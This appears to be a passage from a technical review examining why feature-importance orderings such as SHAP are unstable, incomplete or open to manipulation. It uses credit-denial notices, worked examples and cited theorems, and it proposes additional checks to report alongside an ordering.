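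Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a sample of 20 models often misses an unstable pair. They give the probability of detecting a pair with a true rate of 10% as 60% in some places and 32% in others. The right figure is 32%, because the survey counts only rates above 10%, so at least three of the 20 models must put the pair in the less common order. The 60% figure is close to the 61% probability that at least two models do so, which would be enough if a rate of exactly 10% counted.

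Chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. If each model has a 5% chance of ranking the pair in the opposite order, three or more of the 20 models will do so 7.5% of the time. Among 20 independent pairs of this kind, at least one would reach that threshold 79% of the time. The true share of unstable datasets could therefore be lower than 68% as well as higher.

The survey has other limits, some of which Caraker and colleagues point out. The datasets come mostly from a benchmark collection that may not represent data in practical use, and all the models were boosted trees. With other settings on eight of the datasets, the share ranged from 50% to 75%. The seeds mattered only because each tree trained on a random part of the data. In a separate test where every tree used all the rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings, but changing the training data made the rankings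 unstable again.

### Averages and partial orders

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness, so that a ranking can contain ties. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages each feature's score over them and ranks the averages. Interchangeable features have the same expected score, so their averages converge and DASH treats them as tied. It also treats two features as tied if the average gap between their scores is less than 1.96 standard errors.

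The number of models needed follows the same arithmetic as the number of samples for one model. If Δ is the average gap between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, keeping the wrong order to 5% takes about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the nuclei would need about 120. In the experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25, and to zero for averages of 50. The zero probably means little, because there were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 drawn without repeats uses the same ones.

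Failing to find a gap between two features also doesn't prove that they are tied, since more models might separate them. An average across models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not match any particular model. If income scores 0.30 and debt 0.02 in half the models, and the reverse is true in the other half, both features average 0.16, a score that neither feature has in any of the models.

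A stricter alternative keeps only the comparisons on which all good models agree and leaves every other pair of features unordered, which gives a partial order. According to Caraker and colleagues, Laberge and colleagues studied this kind of consensus in 2023 and concluded that rankings over a set of good models are inherently partial.

The linear example shows how a partial order works. Keep p and q with coefficients of 0.55 and 0.45 and a correlation of 0.95, and add an unrelated feature r with a coefficient of 0.2. The smallest rise in expected squared error that allows each pair to change places is:

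| Comparison in the best model | Extra error needed to reverse it |
|---|---|
| p above q | 0.00025 |
| q above r | 0.0056 |
| p above r | 0.0109 |

If a good model may have up to 0.001 more error than the best one, p and q rank above r in every good model, but the order of p and q varies. If the tolerance is 0.01, the only comparison that holds in every good model is p above r, because p can replace most of q's contribution and q's coefficient can then fall below r's. The partial order therefore depends on the error tolerance, which the analyst has to choose.

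If nine in ten good models rank income above debt, averaging will usually put income first, while the partial order does not rank the two. The partial order is better for a reader who wants conclusions that hold whichever good model training produces, and averaging for one who wants the typical result.

### When correlated features score low together

Global scores computed by retraining without each feature don't rely on one trained model. They can be stable and still rank strongly correlated features near the bottom, because when one is removed, the retrained model can use the other.

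Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, with squared error, a score based on dropping a feature and retraining measures only what that feature adds to the prediction beyond all the others. Suppose the outcome is p + q + 0.5r plus noise, where all three features have a variance of 1, p and q have a correlation of 0.9, and r is independent of both. Dropping p or q alone and retraining raises the error by 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Dropping r raises it by 0.25, so r ranks first, even though dropping p and q together raises the error by 3.8.

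The ordering with r first is correct for deciding which single measurement to stop collecting, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which measurements carry the information behind the predictions. Du and colleagues present these as different questions and don't treat the low scores as errors. To answer the second, they transform the features into independent components, score those, and share the scores among the original features. In a linear model with normally distributed features, this method reproduces a classical way of dividing the explained variance. In this example, p and q get 1.9 each and r gets 0.25.

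The result depends on the chosen transformation, and it describes how the features relate to the outcome in the population, not a particular model. It could help the scientist who studies genes that tend to be active together, but an auditor couldn't use it to find out which of two correlated columns a lender's model uses.

### Reasons for a credit denial

According to Caraker and colleagues, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require US lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a denial. If a lender takes those reasons from the top of an unstable SHAP ordering, the applicant's notice might cite insufficient income under one trained model and too much debt relative to income under another.

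Caraker and colleagues say in their introduction that retraining can put each of these two features first about half the time. Their experiments with credit data give a more mixed picture:

| Data | Correlated features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated applications, 25 models | five kinds of income, correlation 0.7 | the top reason depended on the model for 43.2% of 6,602 denied applicants |
| Simulated borrowers, 25 models | income and debt-to-income ratio, correlation 0.99 | changed places 8% of the time |
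| German loans, 5 models | type of job and having a telephone | changed places 40% of the time |
| Taiwanese credit cards, averages of 25 models | bills from two neighbouring months, correlation 0.95 | still changed places 16% of the time |
| Lending Club loans | three pairs, correlations from 0.50 to 0.86 | no unstable pairs |

The 43.2% appears to count every applicant for whom the 25 models did not all agree, so two models picked at random would disagree less often. In another experiment in the preprint, the top reason did not change at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, but 28% of reasons changed at 0.9. In the German data, neither of the unstable features was among the four most important overall, so their order would rarely affect a notice. The Lending Club features kept their order because their importance differed clearly, as expected from the linear example.

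The most common change in the first simulation was between salary and bonus. An applicant might not care much which of these appears in the notice, since both concern her earnings. A change from income to debt matters more, because it suggests a different way to improve her chances.

Sampling error can produce two different top reasons for the same applicant from the same model, so a lender writing a notice about one decision has to deal with it first. The lender can draw more samples, test whether the leading reasons are distinguishable, or use exact Shapley values if the type of model allows it.

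Retraining raises a different problem because only one of the models made the decision. If that model denied the applicant mainly because of her income, a notice giving that reason is accurate, even if another equally good model would have denied her mainly because of her debt. The disagreement shows only that the reason depended partly on chance in training.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over 25 models and naming tied features together, for example "income and debt-to-income ratio are jointly the primary risk factors". In their simulation, this made the top reason stable for every applicant, and they call such a notice honest and compliant. But if income had an attribution of 0.30 in the lender's own model and debt-to-income ratio had 0.02, the notice would give debt as a main reason when it barely affected the decision. An applicant who paid off her debts and reapplied to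 the same model would gain almost nothing.

But if the lender retrains the model before she reapplies, the new model might rely on debt instead, and the joint reason would have been better advice. A lender could give the reasons from the model that made the decision and use the other models to check whether those reasons are likely to hold after retraining.

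## What an ordering can hide or misstate about a model

The popular SHAP software often fails to reproduce the exact Shapley ordering. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the software's output with exact Shapley values on six small datasets. The software put every pair of features in the right order for only 113 of 3,200 predictions. Even if a lender has exact scores for one fixed model, so that neither sampling error nor retraining can change the order, several natural conclusions from the ordering can be wrong.

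### Backups and partners

The function g(a, b, c) = 0.3a + max(b, c) outputs 1.3 at (1, 1, 1), and b and c are backups for each other because either one can supply the full 1. With 0 as the reference value, occlusion gives a, b and c scores of 0.3, 0 and 0, so a ranks first. Shapley values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, so a ranks last, because whichever of b and c is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. The two methods disagreed in the opposite direction on f = 0.6a + bc, where occlusion ranked a last and Shapley values ranked it first.

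An engineer who reads the occlusion scores might decide to remove both b and c, which would lower the output from 1.3 to 0.3. Each score correctly gives the effect of removing one feature, but the effect of removing both is not the sum of their scores.

It is tempting to blame occlusion and switch to Shapley values, which at least don't give b and c zero. However, Shapley values can't distinguish backups from partners. The three functions below all return 1.3 at (1, 1, 1), and all have Shapley values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5:

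| Function | Fall in output without b | Fall without b and c | Interaction of b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3a + bc | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3a + max(b, c) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.3a + 0.5b + 0.5c | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A company deciding whether to keep paying for the data in column b would want to know which of these three functions its model computes. The Shapley scores and the resulting ordering are the same for all three.

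The last column contains the missing information. If v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the interaction of b and c is

$$I(b,c) = v(\{b,c\}) - v(\{b\}) - v(\{c\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between two features is positive if they do more together than separately, negative if they duplicate each other, and zero if their effects simply add.

A feature ordering can hide interactions between features, which are common in language. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 50% chance of being positive when the words "not" and "bad" are both hidden, 10% when only "bad" is shown, 40% when only "not" is shown, and 70% when both are shown as "not bad". The Shapley values are +25 percentage points for "not" and −5 for "bad". Ordering the words by the size of these values puts "not" well ahead, as if it were praise and "bad" hardly mattered. The interaction between them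 is +70 points, which would tell a reader to treat the two words as a phrase.

Adding up single-feature scores can't reproduce the product bc, which is 0 with only b, 0 with only c, and 1 with both. The best fit gives each feature a score of ⅓, which makes the prediction off by ⅓ in all three cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that linear feature attribution can't model some extremely simple functions, even when they involve only one group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead, using a network that learns the groups during training. A score of 1 for the group {b, c} describes the product exactly, provided that the reader knows both features must be present.

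A report can include interactions between features without listing every pair. A 1,000-word document has 499,500 pairs of words, which is too many to read, but a reader who looks only at the top ten features needs only the 45 pairs among them.

Measuring interactions between pairs can also miss larger groups. In Zhou and Shah's example of a film that is "great, superb and beautiful", any one of the three adjectives may be enough, as in max(b, c, d). Removing two of them from the full sentence changes nothing because the third remains, so the pair's interaction measured by removal is 0. The interaction is −1 when measured by adding words to an empty sentence, as in the formula above. For the product bcd, it is 1 by removal and 0 by addition. Measuring both ways therefore detects both kinds of trio, though the sentence fragments this creates may be unlike anything in the training data.

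### An irrelevant feature in first place

Researchers who explain models with formal logic define relevance strictly. A set of features fixes a prediction if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. In the rate-distortion approach, such a set has zero distortion. The set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would allow the prediction to change. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

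Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. It has four yes-or-no features and behaves like an alarm. Let x₁ = 0 mean that the alarm is armed, and let x₂, x₃ and x₄ be 1 when their sensors fire. The alarm sounds if it is armed and exactly one sensor fires:

| x₂, x₃, x₄ | Output if x₁ = 0 | Output if x₁ = 1 |
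|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The input is (0, 0, 0, 0), an armed alarm with no sensor firing, and the output is 0. The only minimal set is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. If all three sensors are silent, the alarm is silent whether or not it is armed, but if any sensor is left free, it could fire and set off the alarm. So x₁ is irrelevant and the sensors are relevant.

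To compute the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary freely. With no features fixed, the average is 3/16, because the alarm sounds in three of the 16 rows. Fixing x₁, so that the alarm is armed, doubles the average to 3/8. Averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be fixed gives x₁ a score of 0.172 and each sensor −0.120. The irrelevant feature, x₁, therefore ranks first by both signed and absolute value.

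One objection is that the signs already separate the features. The output is 0, the silent sensors lower the average towards it, and x₁ raises the average away from it. A reader who starts from the most negative score would therefore find the sensors first. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that x₁ plays no part in setting this prediction to 0 or in changing it, whatever its sign. They have better evidence in their search of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, at all 16 inputs of each. The last column below divides their counts by the total number of predictions:

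| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one by absolute value | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores exactly 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first outright | 1.90% | 0.16% |

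The third row shows that the problem sometimes occurs even when the signs agree, which answers the objection about signs. But the shares of predictions are much smaller than the shares of functions, and a randomly chosen truth table is a poor model of a trained classifier. The search proves that these errors exist, but it doesn't show how often a lender would encounter them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features above four, there are also functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

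*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example. The model has two features and returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it returns 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the output, yet x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 0.25. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if x₂ is unknown, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if x₂ is known to be 1, so the two effects cancel.

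These Shapley values are correct for a reader who wants to know why the model returned 1 instead of its average of 0.75, because x₂ = 1 accounts for that difference. But most people would take a feature's first place in the ordering to mean that the prediction depends on it, which these values don't show.

### Repairing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva first concluded that Shapley values were unsuitable for explaining models. A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva instead attributed the problem to the choice of value function v(S). *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled (Extended Version)* (2025) maintains that the flaws result solely from that choice.

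Replacing the average with a fixed reference value can still rank an irrelevant feature first. In the alarm example, with 1 as the reference for every feature, x₁ scores 0.25 and each sensor scores about −0.083. The solution adapts an idea from the study of voting power, where a coalition either wins or loses. Let v(S) be 1 if S fixes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the alarm example, x₁ now scores 0 and each sensor scores ⅓. In the two-feature model, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. An irrelevant feature can never turn a losing set into a winning one, so it always scores 0.

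The repaired scores can be much harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. If a repaired score is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant, computing the score also decides relevance, so it can't be done in polynomial time for these circuits unless P = NP. The repaired scores are easier to compute for some classifiers, including decision trees. Létoffé and colleagues also propose a change to the SHAP software that adds almost no running time but removes only some of the errors.

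The repair also loses the units that made Shapley values attractive. The new scores always add up to 1, so a bank can no longer use them to tell an applicant that missed payments account for 15 of 24 percentage points.

Logical relevance also counts every combination of values, including ones that never occur. A pixel is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, even if the set needs it only because of meaningless images. In a neural network that classifies photographs, a large share of the pixels would probably be relevant by this definition, so knowing that a pixel is relevant wouldn't help much. The definition works best for models with a few input columns, where most combinations of values can occur.

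### What high and low scores imply about nearby inputs

Many people want to know how changing a feature would affect a model's output. For example, an applicant might ask whether more savings would improve her chances, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions.

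The family consists of methods with two properties:

- *Complete* methods give scores that sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference values.
- *Linear* methods, when the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, give a feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose a lender's model adds the contribution of savings to that of the other features, and savings contribute 0.2 to the approval score for someone with none and 0.7 for someone with €20,000. If the reference is no savings, any complete and linear method must give an applicant's €20,000 an attribution of 0.5, whether the contribution rises steadily and keeps rising beyond €20,000, levels off at €15,000, or peaks at 0.8 at €10,000 and then falls by 0.01 for each further €1,000.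 Saving more would raise the applicant's approval score in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third.

The general theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers any two ways the output might respond to one feature near the input, such as rising and falling. For each of them, and for any score, there is a model that responds that way and for which the feature gets that score. The scores therefore can't be used to tell rising models from falling ones. If a test uses only the scores, its guaranteed probability of recognising a rising model and its guaranteed probability of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. An ordering is computed from the scores, so a test that uses only the ordering can't do better.

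The proof assumes that some reference values lie outside the range of changes being considered. It also assumes a class of models flexible enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour near the input and so correctly shows the effect of a small enough change.

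The theorem concerns what a user can infer from methods that have both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Two papers from 2026 misdescribe it. Caraker and colleagues report it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, and Sarpong and Commey report it as a proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties.

A worst-case theorem leaves open the possibility that attribution scores are more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues first tested the simple functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of reference distributions, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and compared the scores with how the output changed when one feature moved by up to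 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both on which direction raises the output and on whether the output is sensitive to the feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some simple tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

People use the scores to predict the effects of changes, although completeness is arguably just a rule for sharing out a difference and was never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Those researchers could have changed the rule and run the model again. In their own experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues settle each question with 20 altered copies of the input, far fewer runs than SHAP usually needs. This is clearly the better method for a few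 named features, but testing every pixel of a photograph this way would take millions of runs.

### First places, absent features and low ranks

Some errors come from the format of an ordering, whichever attribution method produced it. Every ordering has a first feature, even when the model barely uses its input. Suppose a lender's model gives nearly everyone a default risk of 12%, income moves this by at most 0.2 percentage points, and debt by at most 0.1. If income ranks first for 90% of applicants, a report that it was "the leading factor in 90% of decisions" would be true, but it would suggest that the model relies heavily on income, when no feature changes its predictions much.

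An ordering also can't include something that isn't in the input. Suppose a spam filter returns 0.9 − 0.6k, where k is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book and 0 otherwise. For an email from a stranger, k = 0 and the output is 0.9. With 0 as the reference value, k scores 0 and comes last, although the sender's absence from the address book is the main reason for the high output. With ½ as the reference, which suits a user who knows half the people who write to her, k scores 0.3. A better reference can therefore solve the problem when the features are columns in a table.

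An ordering of the words in a text can't include missing words, even when their absence affects the model's output. If a model rates a patient's note as low risk because the note doesn't mention chest pain, no ordering of the note's words can contain "chest pain". To test the effect of the omission, someone has to think of the phrase, as a doctor might well do, add it to the note and run the model again.

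Low ranks cause the most serious mistakes, because people use them to conclude that a model does not discriminate. A past bankruptcy or a protected attribute can decide a few loan applications and still rank near the bottom for the whole model. If the protected attribute lowers the approval score by 0.5 for 1% of applicants and has no effect on the others, its average absolute attribution is only 0.005.

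Local orderings carry the same danger. If the threshold for approval is 0.500 and an applicant scores 0.498, an attribute that contributed −0.004 changed the decision, no matter how many features rank above it. An attribute can affect the output even when its Shapley value is exactly 0. Suppose x₁ is the protected attribute in the two-feature model that returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. Its Shapley value at (1, 1) is 0, but changing it to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5.

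An auditor can avoid these errors by changing the attribute in each record, as in the postcode example, and counting the decisions that change. This test doesn't detect columns that stand in for the attribute, and Caraker and colleagues argue that SHAP-based audits for such columns are unreliable when the features are strongly correlated.

### Orderings that someone has manipulated

People can also manipulate orderings deliberately. Research on this goes back to at least 2019, when Ghorbani and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could alter its relevance map without changing the prediction. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that it was possible to build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

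A function as simple as max(x, y) is open to the first kind of attack. At (1, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is 1 for x and 0 for y. At (0.99, 1), the output is still 1, but the gradients have swapped, so a change of 0.01 in each feature has reversed the ordering. The Shapley order reverses too, but its scores only move between 0.505 and 0.495, which shows that the two features were nearly tied, while the gradient scores of 1 and 0 do not.

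The second kind exploits the artificial inputs that many methods need. Suppose a lender's records contain ten pairs of columns that always agree, such as age and year of birth. A dishonest developer writes a model that discriminates when all ten pairs agree and otherwise ignores the protected attribute. To explain a decision, a LIME-style method runs the model on mixtures of the applicant's record and another record. If each column is equally likely to come from either record, all ten pairs agree in only about one mixture in 1,000. The scores therefore reflect almost only the harmless rule, even though the model applies the discriminatory rule to every real applicant.

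Later theory suggests that better scoring rules of the same kind won't remove this weakness. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof shows how to construct a model that combines any behaviour near an input with any score, so a developer who wants a feature to score 0 has a model to aim for. The proof doesn't show that this model would also be accurate for other customers, which a real lender would need. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still list manipulation among the common failures, and say it is well documented that someone can produce arbitrary relevance maps with negligible changes to the prediction.

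A test that changes one feature in a real record is harder to evade. If the auditor switches only the protected attribute, all ten pairs still agree, and the auditor sees the model discriminate. The developer could try to detect this change too, but only if other columns reveal the attribute's original value.

### What to report beside an ordering

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attribution scores. Stating the reference value, for example, would let a reader notice that the spam filter's reference made it impossible for an unknown sender to rank above last. Most of the other errors need one more result as well:

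| Mistaken conclusion | Smallest addition that prevents it |
|---|---|
| Two features are dispensable because removing either changes nothing | The effect of removing both |
| Two features matter separately | Their interaction |
| The prediction depends on the top feature | A minimal set that fixes the prediction |
| Raising a feature with a positive score raises the output | The output after raising it |
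| The top feature matters a lot | Its score, beside the model's output |
| Every feature in the list plays a part | A cut-off, with the rule used to choose it |
| Nothing missing from the input mattered | The output after adding the missing item |
| A low-ranked protected attribute is unused | The number of decisions that change when only the attribute changes |
| The ordering describes how the model treats real people | The same single changes, made to real records |

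The scores require no extra model runs if the method has already computed them. Measuring all 45 pairwise interactions among the ten highest-ranked features, both by removing features from the full input and by adding them to the empty input, takes 112 runs: one on the full input, one on the empty input, 20 with a single feature removed or added, and 90 with a pair removed or added.

A minimal set takes the most computation to find. The usual procedure starts with all the features and drops each one in turn, putting it back if the remaining features no longer determine the prediction. For the alarm, this drops x₁ and keeps the three sensors. The procedure needs only one check per feature, but each check has to cover every combination of values the dropped features could take. That is easy for a small decision tree but usually infeasible for a large neural network, where random sampling can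 show that a set doesn't determine the prediction but can't prove that it does.
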